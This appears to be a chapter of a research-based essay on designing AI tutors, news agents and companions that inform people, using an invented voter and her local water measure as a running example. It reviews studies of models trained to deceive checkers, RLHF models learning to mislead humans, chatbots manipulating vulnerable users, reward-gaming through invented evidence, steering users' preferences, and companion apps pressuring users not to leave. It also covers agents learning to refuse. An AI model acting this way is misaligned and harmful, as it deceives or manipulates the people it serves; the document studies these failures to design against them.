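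Another approach rewards a model for correct answers that a weaker reader can verify. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this approach using school maths problems. A small model, the checker, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model is rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepts. In other rounds, the larger model plays a "sneaky" role and is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the checker accepts. The checker then trains on those solutions.

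People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. The method can make true answers easier to verify, but it also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which a company would have to keep away from users. Solutions to maths problems contain everything a checker needs, but to catch the missing grant, a checker for Ruth's agent would have to read the town's documents as well as the reply.

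### Tests on real learners

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers on tutoring with language models. Ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one of those tested delayed recall or the ability to apply the knowledge to new material. Many of the other papers had different aims, such as building a better simulated student, but the evidence on lasting knowledge is thin.

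Large tests with human participants are feasible. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI tutoring produced gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. The study did not use participants' gains to train the AI tutors.

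In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to training a system on real learning. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, but half followed a fixed sequence of practice problems, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the others. The algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their attempts and chatbot conversations, simulated possible sequences of problems, and chose the next problem from the best sequence. On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The analysis excludes dropouts and some other participants, leaving 770 of 1,047, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

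The table sets out how far people have taken part in testing each method.

| Method | Source of the training signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a summary | A question-answering model | Answered questions from the text or judged whether it was sufficient |
| Student's probability of the solution | A student model | Nothing |
| Tutoring without giving answers away | A simulated student and model judges | Nothing |
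| Ratings after the outcome | Simulated customers and raters | Shopped with the finished chatbots |
| Solutions that are easy to check | A small checker model | Checked solutions against the clock |
| Adaptive practice problems | Estimates of real students' mastery | Took an exam after five months |

Only the last row shows people knowing more some time after training changed the product, and that training affected the choice of problems, not what the chatbot said. A company could extend the idea to the chatbot's replies. It could quiz a random sample of users a week after a conversation and train a model to predict their scores from the conversation. It could then use those predictions as a reward, much as Meta used predictions of whether a user would write again.

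### A reward worked through

Suppose a team trains Ruth's agent on the fall in a user's Brier score and subtracts a penalty for each new false belief:

R = (B_before − B_after) − 0.1 × F

B is the average squared gap between the user's stated probabilities and the truth. F counts the wrong answers that the user is now at least 80% sure of but wasn't before. The penalty of 0.1 for each of these answers roughly cancels the benefit of raising someone's belief in one of four true statements from 36% to 90%.

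Ruth tells the agent that she is leaning towards voting yes and asks whether that makes sense. A flattering reply praises her public spirit and tells her that the measure costs only $120 a year, that all the money goes on pipes, and that this is the town's one chance to fix the problem. A lecturing reply explains the history of municipal borrowing in 900 accurate words and reaches the state grant near the end, after Ruth has stopped reading. A good reply gives the measure's cost and purpose in a sentence, then explains the opponents' point about the grant.

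The table shows how likely Ruth thinks each of four statements is to be true, before and after each reply. The figures are invented.

| Statement | Before | Flattering | Lecturing | Well-judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average cost is about $120 a year (true) | 50% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| All the money would go on pipes (true) | 50% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Borrowing now rules out a state grant (true) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
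| The town has no other funding to apply for (false) | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Brier score | 0.338 | 0.288 | 0.263 | 0.018 |
| Fall in Brier score | | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.320 |
| Penalty | | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | −0.050 | 0.075 | 0.320 |

The flattering reply improves Ruth's Brier score because it teaches her two true things and one false one, but the penalty makes its reward negative. Without the penalty, training would still favour the well-judged reply. However, in conversations where the agent never found a well-judged reply, it could learn that a pleasant falsehood earns more reward than saying nothing.

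The penalty can also be too large. Refusing to discuss the measure would earn zero, so if the penalties for misunderstandings outweighed the rewards for informing people on average, the agent would learn to refuse. The team should therefore track the share of questions the agent declines to answer.

### Teaching to the quiz

If the quiz covered only the first two statements, the flattering and well-judged replies would both earn 0.24 and the lecture 0.15. The agent would have no incentive to mention the grant, and flattering Ruth would not lower its score. Even with all four statements, repeated training on similar quizzes would teach the agent to recite whatever ballot questions usually cover.

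One remedy is to test the student on new variants of the problem, as Macina and colleagues did. When they used the original problem instead, the tutor gave away the solution in 47% of conversations rather than 31%. A model that scores teaching also rated the tutor's replies above those of human teachers 56% of the time rather than 78%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

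For Ruth's agent, a separate system could use the town's documents and both campaigns' statements to write new quiz questions, including transfer questions, for each training conversation. The agent would not see them. Someone would still need to check that the questions cover what matters, because if every quiz omits the same important point, the agent can score well without teaching it.

### Simulated learners unlike people

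A simulated Ruth would probably read all 900 words of the lecture. If she took in everything, the lecture would score 0.32, the same as the well-judged short reply, and training would not favor the short one. The model simulating her might also have learned how state grants work from its training data, or it might accept a correction that a real voter would resist.

Language models trained as assistants simulate people poorly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real maths tutoring conversations and found that models simply told to act as students performed poorly. Further training helped considerably but left clear shortcomings. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users, because they state their needs clearly and cooperate. When the simulated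 user was a model trained on real people's messages instead of an assistant, GPT-4o's score on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trains student simulators on records of real learners, first on many students together and then on one at a time. The simulated chess players chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% when GPT-5.4 imitated the real players. The team then used a simulator trained on the pooled records to train a chess tutor. Eight competitive players judged 90.5% of that tutor's replies free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

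That comparison favors the simulator, because its reward also included checks for errors about the board and for teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked. The error check may explain much of the gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues also count a simulator as responsive when it reaches the correct move after receiving guidance, whether or not the real player would have, so a simulator can score well by being easier to teach than a person. The players rated the tutor's advice, so it's unknown whether the advice improved their chess.

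A more direct check would compare a simulator's scores with people's. Thirty people could read each of 200 replies and take a quiz a week later, and the company would keep the simulator only if it ranked the replies in much the same order as the quiz scores did. With 30 readers per reply, each reply's average score would have a standard error of about 0.18 SD, which is precise enough to tell a very good reply from a very bad one but not to separate two similar ones.

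### Convincing people instead of informing them

A reward based on people's judgements can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, without telling the models to deceive, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The models became no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 for programming problems.

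The Brier reward guards against this only for statements on the quiz. An agent could move Ruth from 50% to 90% on a true statement by inventing an engineer's report to support it. Her quiz score would improve, and her false belief in the report would not count against the agent. An honest reply that described real but patchy evidence might move her only to 75% and so receive a smaller reward.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about political issues. Training the models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Much of the effect came from filling replies with facts and evidence. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the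 models' claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded movement towards a chosen side, whereas the Brier reward counts only movement towards the truth, so their findings don't mean that every reward for changing beliefs will produce falsehoods. But both rewards encourage a model to change people's beliefs quickly, and invented evidence can do that. The agent therefore needs a rule like Macina and colleagues' gate, which withholds the reward if any claim in the conversation is false, including claims the quiz doesn't cover. The model that checks the claims needs sources to look them up in, or the agent will be rewarded for whatever sounds plausible.

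A company could also run a test inspired by Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solutions. It could show consenting testers some replies containing deliberate errors, count how many errors they catch, and correct the errors afterwards. If testers believed the false replies as readily as the true ones, the agent would have taught them to trust it rather than to judge what it tells them.

### Users who are easy to sway

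Average scores can hide a model that treats a few people badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also from 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them. They behaved well with everyone else, so testing them on typical users would not have revealed the problem.

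Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some cases but backfired in others, sometimes leading the chatbot to manipulate in subtler ways. The experiments were simulated, so they show what training can produce but not how often it does so in real products.

The Brier reward is most worrying with users who believe whatever the agent tells them, because the agent can earn its full reward from them by asserting things confidently, without giving reasons. The team could have simulated users with very different personalities ask the agent the same question, then look for claims or pressure that appear only in its replies to the trusting ones. It could also cap the reward from any single conversation, which would reduce the incentive but not remove it. Reporting quiz results separately for less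 confident users would also help, but only if the quiz included the claims the agent makes to them.

### Changing what people want to know

An agent scored on how well users learn the topics they choose can raise its score by changing their choices. Suppose Ruth begins by asking to understand everything on her ballot, including Measure W, which concerns water finance. Simple facts about candidates are easier to teach, so the agent praises her interest in the candidates until she stops asking about the measure. Her scores rise on the topics she now says she wants, and she may be happy with the change.

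Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in a 2024 theoretical paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system that can affect what people want can score well by making them want what it already provides. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and found that each either allowed influence people might object to or was too cautious to be useful. Judging the agent by Ruth's original wishes would stop it from steering her, but would also penalise the agent if she learned something that gave her good reason to change her mind.

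In earlier work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting how people's preferences would develop under a system the designers consider safe, then penalising a new system for shifting preferences much further than predicted. The method worked with simulated users. For Ruth's agent, the team could record which topics users choose with a plain version that makes no suggestions, and compare them with the choices of users who have the trained version. It could also base each user's quiz on the topics they asked for at the start, adding any they raise later and keeping the original ones. Ruth would still get a question about the grant, even if the agent had talked her out of asking about it.

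## Building a news agent

A news agent has to decide what to tell someone who hasn't asked for anything, whereas a chatbot can wait for a question. If Ruth's agent sends her a ten-minute briefing every morning, it has to pick outlets, choose a handful of stories from thousands, shorten them and decide which sources to show.

### News agents in use

Many people already get news from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% of people surveyed worldwide in a year, though only 1% call AI their main news source. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom found that one in five people use AI to get news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

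Worldwide, 42% of users ask follow-up questions about the news, the most common use, and 35% ask for the latest news. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million publicly released AI conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. In those political conversations, people mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion.

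Some news organisations have built their own systems. ChatEurope, a European media project, says its chatbot bases its answers only on vetted news articles. This rule guards against unreliable sources, but the answers can still leave out relevant information.

At the Norwegian newspaper VG, editors assemble most of the front page, and an algorithm fills some slots with paywalled articles, ranked by how likely they are to persuade each reader to subscribe. That aim is closer to retaining readers than to informing them. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, including a VG employee, describes the system.

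### How accurate AI news answers are

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They asked each assistant 30 news questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they marked. Sourcing problems were the most common, found in 31% of answers, usually because the cited page didn't support the claim or the answer cited nothing. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

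Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources. Excluding Gemini, the overall rate of significant problems would be about 34%. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which is harder than answering from any source. The broadcasters who marked the answers compete with these assistants for audiences, so they had a stake in the results.

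The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers its own journalists marked, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. The assistants had changed considerably by July 2026, but the EBU was still citing the 45% figure that month, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

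*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more recent news. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Having written the questions may have helped Gemini 3 Flash slightly.

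These results are compatible with the broadcasters' findings. A chatbot could pick the right option while citing a useless source, and the broadcasters would have marked that answer down. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% on average.

Small error rates also add up over a briefing. If an agent is right about each detail 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five details all right 77% of the time. At 84% per detail, that falls to 42%. The main facts of a story are probably easier to get right than the fine details in these questions, but a ten-minute briefing contains many more than five facts.

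Follow-up questions can also mislead the agent if they contain a false premise. Models that answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19–70% correctly when the question contained a subtle false premise, and the most easily misled model accepted the premise 64% of the time. If Ruth misremembers a story and asks why the state rejected her town's grant application, the agent should tell her that the town hasn't applied.

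### Choosing the outlets

More than 70% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues found occurred because the chatbot's search returned the wrong page or nothing relevant. When the chatbot found the right page, it usually gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Ruth's agent could fail in a similar way if its search returned national coverage instead of the one local paper that reports on her council.

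An open search can also bring in propaganda, and Reporters Without Borders (RSF) warns in Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) that chatbots pass it on. But *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines they might replace, whereas the AI summaries above search results did worse, as Huo reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026).

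A closed list of sources like ChatEurope's reduces the danger, but it could exclude the town clerk's cost estimate or a state agency's grant rules. The agent could instead search widely for leads and state as fact only what it can trace to an approved outlet or an original document.

The search method can also make results less relevant. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, Jaidka and Furniturewala tested a method that OpenAI suggests for news. GPT-4o writes several search queries, drafts an imaginary answer with placeholders for names, and ranks articles by how closely they resemble that draft, so an article reporting something unexpected could rank low. Across 80,640 political queries in 11 countries, this method returned less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News. The researchers searched a news database rather than using ChatGPT's web search, so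 the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

### Whether a news agent widens knowledge gaps

In the experiment that accompanied this audit, some people read a list of articles and others discussed the articles with a chatbot. Discussing articles from the GPT-4o method raised knowledge by 0.41 SD compared with reading a Google News list, and discussing articles from Google News raised it by 0.33 SD. Reading a list of the articles from the GPT-4o method made no detectable difference. The conversation seems to have helped more than the choice of articles. But the researchers had given the chatbot the quiz questions and told it to help people reason through them, so part of the gain came from coaching for the quiz.

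*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* warns of wider gender gaps in its abstract, but its supplementary tables are hard to reconcile with that warning. Among people who read the Google News list, men gained about 0.22 SD more knowledge than women. Among chatbot users, women gained more than men, by about 0.08 SD with the GPT-4o articles and about 0.41 SD with Google's. The supplement also labels what appears to be one measure "misinformation susceptibility" in one table and the opposite, "misinformation discernment", in another. Either reading contradicts part of the abstract, because the chatbots mainly harmed men if the measure is discernment, and the GPT-4o chatbot made people harder to fool if it is susceptibility.

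News agents can also widen knowledge gaps simply because informed people use them more. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. An agent that teaches all its users equally well could still widen the gap between them and people who don't use it.

### Choosing the stories

A story deserves a place in Ruth's briefing if it matters, she doesn't already know it and she is likely to understand it. It also uses up some of her ten minutes. A simple selection rule is:

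Score = importance × chance she doesn't know it × chance she will understand it ÷ minutes

The two chances come from the knowledge-gap recommender described earlier. The Add News experiment matched stories to people's interests without estimating what they already knew. Importance is scored from 0 to 10, and the company still has to decide who scores it. The table applies the rule to five invented stories, then replaces importance with the percentage of readers predicted by a model to click.

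| Story | Importance | Doesn't know | Will understand | Minutes | Score | Expected clicks | Score using clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's bus route changes on Monday | 4 | 80% | 95% | 1 | 3.04 | 5% | 3.80 |
| Borrowing would rule out a state water grant | 9 | 90% | 60% | 4 | 1.22 | 5% | 0.68 |
| Two local hospitals plan to merge | 7 | 70% | 50% | 3 | 0.82 | 10% | 1.17 |
| Congress passes a budget | 8 | 30% | 80% | 3 | 0.64 | 20% | 1.60 |
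| An actor files for divorce | 1 | 70% | 100% | 2 | 0.35 | 40% | 14.00 |

Under the original rule, the agent picks the stories about the bus, the grant and the hospitals, which fill eight minutes. The budget story is fairly important, but Ruth has probably heard about it, and it doesn't fit in the time left. If clicks replace importance in the rule, the divorce comes first, followed by the bus, the budget and the hospitals. These take nine minutes, so the four-minute grant story drops out. The agent still favours news that Ruth doesn't know and will understand, but it no longer tells her what she most needs to know before the vote on Measure W.

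An importance rating that is 30% too low makes the final score 30% too low. If a model rates the hospital merger 5 instead of 7, the merger's score falls to 0.58 and the budget story replaces it. If the model rates the grant 4 instead of 9, the merger and the budget story both move ahead of it and leave too little time for it.

Random errors partly cancel out over many mornings, but a model that consistently underrates local news will omit the same kind of story every day, and the company will never learn this from Ruth's clicks. The company could have editors rate a random sample of 200 rejected stories each week without seeing the model's scores. It could also list the headlines of a few rejected stories beneath the briefing, so that readers can complain if one should have been included.

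### Deciding how much to summarise

The agent could cut the grant story to one minute to make room for the budget story, worth 1.92. If the cut lowered Ruth's chance of understanding the grant story from 60% to 30%, that story's value before dividing by minutes would fall from 4.86 to 2.43. The four stories would then total 9.84 in eight minutes, less than the 10.35 from the original three in the same time.

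So the longer version is better for the briefing, even though the shorter one scores higher per minute. When each story can run at several lengths, the agent should compare whole briefings instead of picking the highest scores one by one. Otherwise it will tend to produce a string of short items that Ruth only half understands.

### Showing sources and disagreement

A news agent should link every important claim to the passage that supports it and give the outlet, author and date. It should also check what kind of item it is citing. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as evidence.

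In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes, including wording that didn't appear in any source. Ordinary software can compare each quotation with the original text and remove any that don't match. Checking whether a source supports a paraphrase is harder, so the company should regularly have people review a sample.

When people disagree about a topic, the agent needs to search beyond the user's wording. Ruth might ask about the benefits of Measure W and receive an accurate answer that lists only benefits. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that narrow questions and search tools optimised for relevance can combine to reinforce people's beliefs. Changing the algorithm reduced this effect more than trying to change how people search. Ruth's agent could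 automatically run a second search for the measure's costs and its opponents' arguments.

Presenting several viewpoints may also help an agent reach people who distrust the news, according to PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, which describes a study of people who believe in conspiracy theories. But an agent that treats a false claim as one side of an open question can earn their trust without informing them. For example, it should say that people disagree about whether Measure W is worth $120 a year, but it should not present the $120 figure as a matter of opinion if both campaigns accept it.

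### Correcting yesterday's errors

News answers often go wrong because the facts have changed. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each identified Francis as the pope in answers to a broadcaster, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Another Copilot answer cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers. Someone who gets a wrong answer on Sunday won't learn that the chatbot gave the right one on Monday unless they ask again.

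A news agent can get corrections to the people who saw a mistake because it sends its answers to them directly. It should record each claim with its source, its date and the users who received it. If a source issues a correction or a fact changes, the agent can find those users and put the correction at the top of their next briefing. Users who never saw the mistake don't need to read about it. The correction should state both versions, for example, "Yesterday's briefing said the vote was on Thursday. It is on Tuesday."

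The agent should label an update differently from a correction. A death toll that rises as rescuers find more bodies doesn't mean yesterday's report was wrong. But if the agent presented a provisional figure as final, it made an error and should say so.

### When to notify and when to stop

A notification is worth sending if Ruth would lose something by waiting for the next briefing. The agent could multiply the story's importance by the chance that she doesn't know it and by the share of its value she would lose by waiting, then compare the result with how much the interruption would disturb her.

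Suppose the company has the agent interrupt Ruth only for scores above 3. If her polling place moves on the afternoon of the vote, the score is 9 × 0.9 × 1 = 8.1, so the agent should notify her at once. News of a serious earthquake abroad might score 9 × 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3, so it can wait until morning. A correction to the date of the vote might be too urgent to wait.

Notifications can help people learn, as in the experiment where Altay and colleagues had people follow news accounts. The company therefore shouldn't set the penalty for sending notifications too high. It could try different penalties with random groups of users and judge them by test scores and by how many people turn notifications off, not by how often people open the app.

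The agent also needs a rule for ending the briefing. After the bus, the grant and the hospitals, Ruth has two minutes left, and only the divorce fits. If the company requires each story to score at least 0.5, the agent will leave the divorce out and finish after eight minutes. A company that judges the agent by how much time people spend with it would have a reason to lower that minimum.

Sometimes the agent should also hold off on answering. In the broadcasters' study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, and 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems other than sourcing. Google is more cautious with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to the Reuters Institute, it switches them off for some searches about breaking news and shows original reports instead. Ruth's agent could report what officials have confirmed,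 say what is still unknown and offer to follow up.

### Personal relevance and a shared agenda

Ruth's briefing is useful partly because it includes personal items that a national editor would never choose, such as her bus route and the state grant. Personalisation can also help more articles get seen. On VG's front page in June 2023, the algorithm spread its selections of paywalled articles much more evenly than editors did. On a scale where 0 means every article appears equally often and values near 1 mean a few dominate, the algorithm scored 0.46 and the editors 0.83. The variety of topics was similar, and readers clicked on 3% of the algorithm's selections and 2% of the editors'.

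This evidence concerns sport, entertainment and other soft news. VG still leaves the top of its front page to editors, who typically reserve the first three rows for the most important current events. This reflects the main argument for a shared agenda, that people need some common knowledge to discuss public decisions and hold officials to account. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that highly personalised news could splinter public debate. Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots draw on different sources for the same questions, so some fragmentation can occur without personalisation.

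A company can reserve part of each briefing for stories that everyone receives. If today's shared story is the one about the budget, it replaces the one about hospitals, and Ruth's total falls from 10.35 to 9.82, or about 5%. That seems a small loss, especially since the selection rule doesn't count the value of neighbours knowing the same thing. But everyone should get the shared story in a form they can understand, and Ruth should be able to skip it.

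### Complete answers and the publishers behind them

Ruth's agent can tell her about the grant only if someone has reported it or published the rules. If she reads the summary and never visits the local paper, the paper may lose advertising income and a possible subscriber. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the US. The figures don't show how much of the decline was due to AI.

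Survey results differ on how often people follow an AI system's links. The Decoder's figure of 4% who regularly click through to original sources is a share of everyone surveyed, according to the Reuters Institute, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. This implies that roughly 44% of those users say they always or often click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from another survey, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. People may also overstate how often they click.

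Publishers object that agents use their work while hiding where it came from. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, warns that without proper attribution, news organisations lose the ability to produce fact-checked journalism. Agents also benefit from publishers' reputations, since people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands they cite (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). Publishers may lose trust when agents make mistakes, because 42% of UK adults say they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

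The case for complete answers is that they serve the reader. Ruth has ten minutes, and sending her to five websites would use up much of that time. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots raised political knowledge about as much as searching did, so she may learn as much without visiting the sites. An agent that had to produce clicks for publishers would also have a reason to hold back the most important fact.

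The agent should therefore give Ruth the full answer and link to the original where the original offers more. The company could pay publishers for the facts the agent uses, whether or not anyone clicks the link. Suppose the agent has 2,000 subscribers in the town, the company sets aside $1 a month from each subscription, and the local paper supplies a fifth of the facts in those subscribers' briefings. The paper would receive $400 a month, which wouldn't pay for a reporter. Paying more for facts that no other outlet had reported would help, but a paper in a town this small would probably still need readers who subscribe to it directly.

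## Building a companion that informs and lets people go

A news agent can stop when it has nothing more worth telling, but a companion has no such stopping point because its users come for the conversation itself. If a company tunes a companion for long sessions and return visits, the effect is easiest to see when a user tries to leave.

### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined goodbyes on six companion apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai), 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

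The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others, it sold no premium extras. Flourish shows that a companion can let people go, but it doesn't show why the other five didn't. Their developers may have written manipulative replies into the apps' instructions, or training for engagement may have produced them.

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. In another, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. An asterisk marks ratings significantly higher than those for the neutral reply.

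| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds spent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74* |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60* |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70* |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking. In the study, people who got the hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", sent up to 14 times more messages than people who got a neutral reply. That figure is so large partly because the neutral group sent almost none. The hint added less than a minute and a half, but a companion could use it every evening.

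People's ratings of their own feelings linked the extra messages to anger and, after the hint, to curiosity, but not to enjoyment. About three-quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

Three of the manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit. The hint kept people longest without having that effect, so a company that tracked session length and cancellations would probably see no reason to remove it.

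### What experiments have found about well-being

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a companion's friendliness affects people over a month. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm, joked, simulated emotion and talked about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for a short conversation every weekday.

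Users rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that gap grew. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to miss the companion more while liking it less.

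Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social ties (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The researchers also assigned topics at random, and people who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. These results compare kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether someone would be better off without one.

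Trials with other comparisons have had mixed results, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). In a study De Freitas co-wrote, a wellness companion improved students' well-being over six weeks compared with having no app. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, a companion did no more for loneliness or social health than word games. Texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the pairs had met briefly beforehand. Talking with a companion can relieve loneliness for the moment, but the relief did not build up over a week.

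### What goes with heavier use

The best-known evidence that companions make people lonely is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a kind of topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes.

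Participants who talked to the chatbot longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and depended more on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. One possible explanation is that people talk more when they are having a bad month. The comparison between voice and text is also uncertain. Voice users were slightly less lonely and dependent only in an analysis that held time spent constant, and voice itself led people to talk longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

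*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed over 3 million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Companies should therefore report on their heaviest users separately.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or personal use had lower well-being, and less time with others in person largely accounted for the link. The associations were small, about 0.02 to 0.03 SD along each path. The second survey measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline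 connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports another study in which mental health and offline connections moved in opposite directions.

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies and found meaningful bonds, but no proof of attachment in the psychological sense or of a distinct behavioural addiction. Attachment in that sense means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing the confidence to explore from them and suffering when apart. De Freitas argues that all four signs do appear, but concedes that the evidence on confidence to explore is the most tentative.

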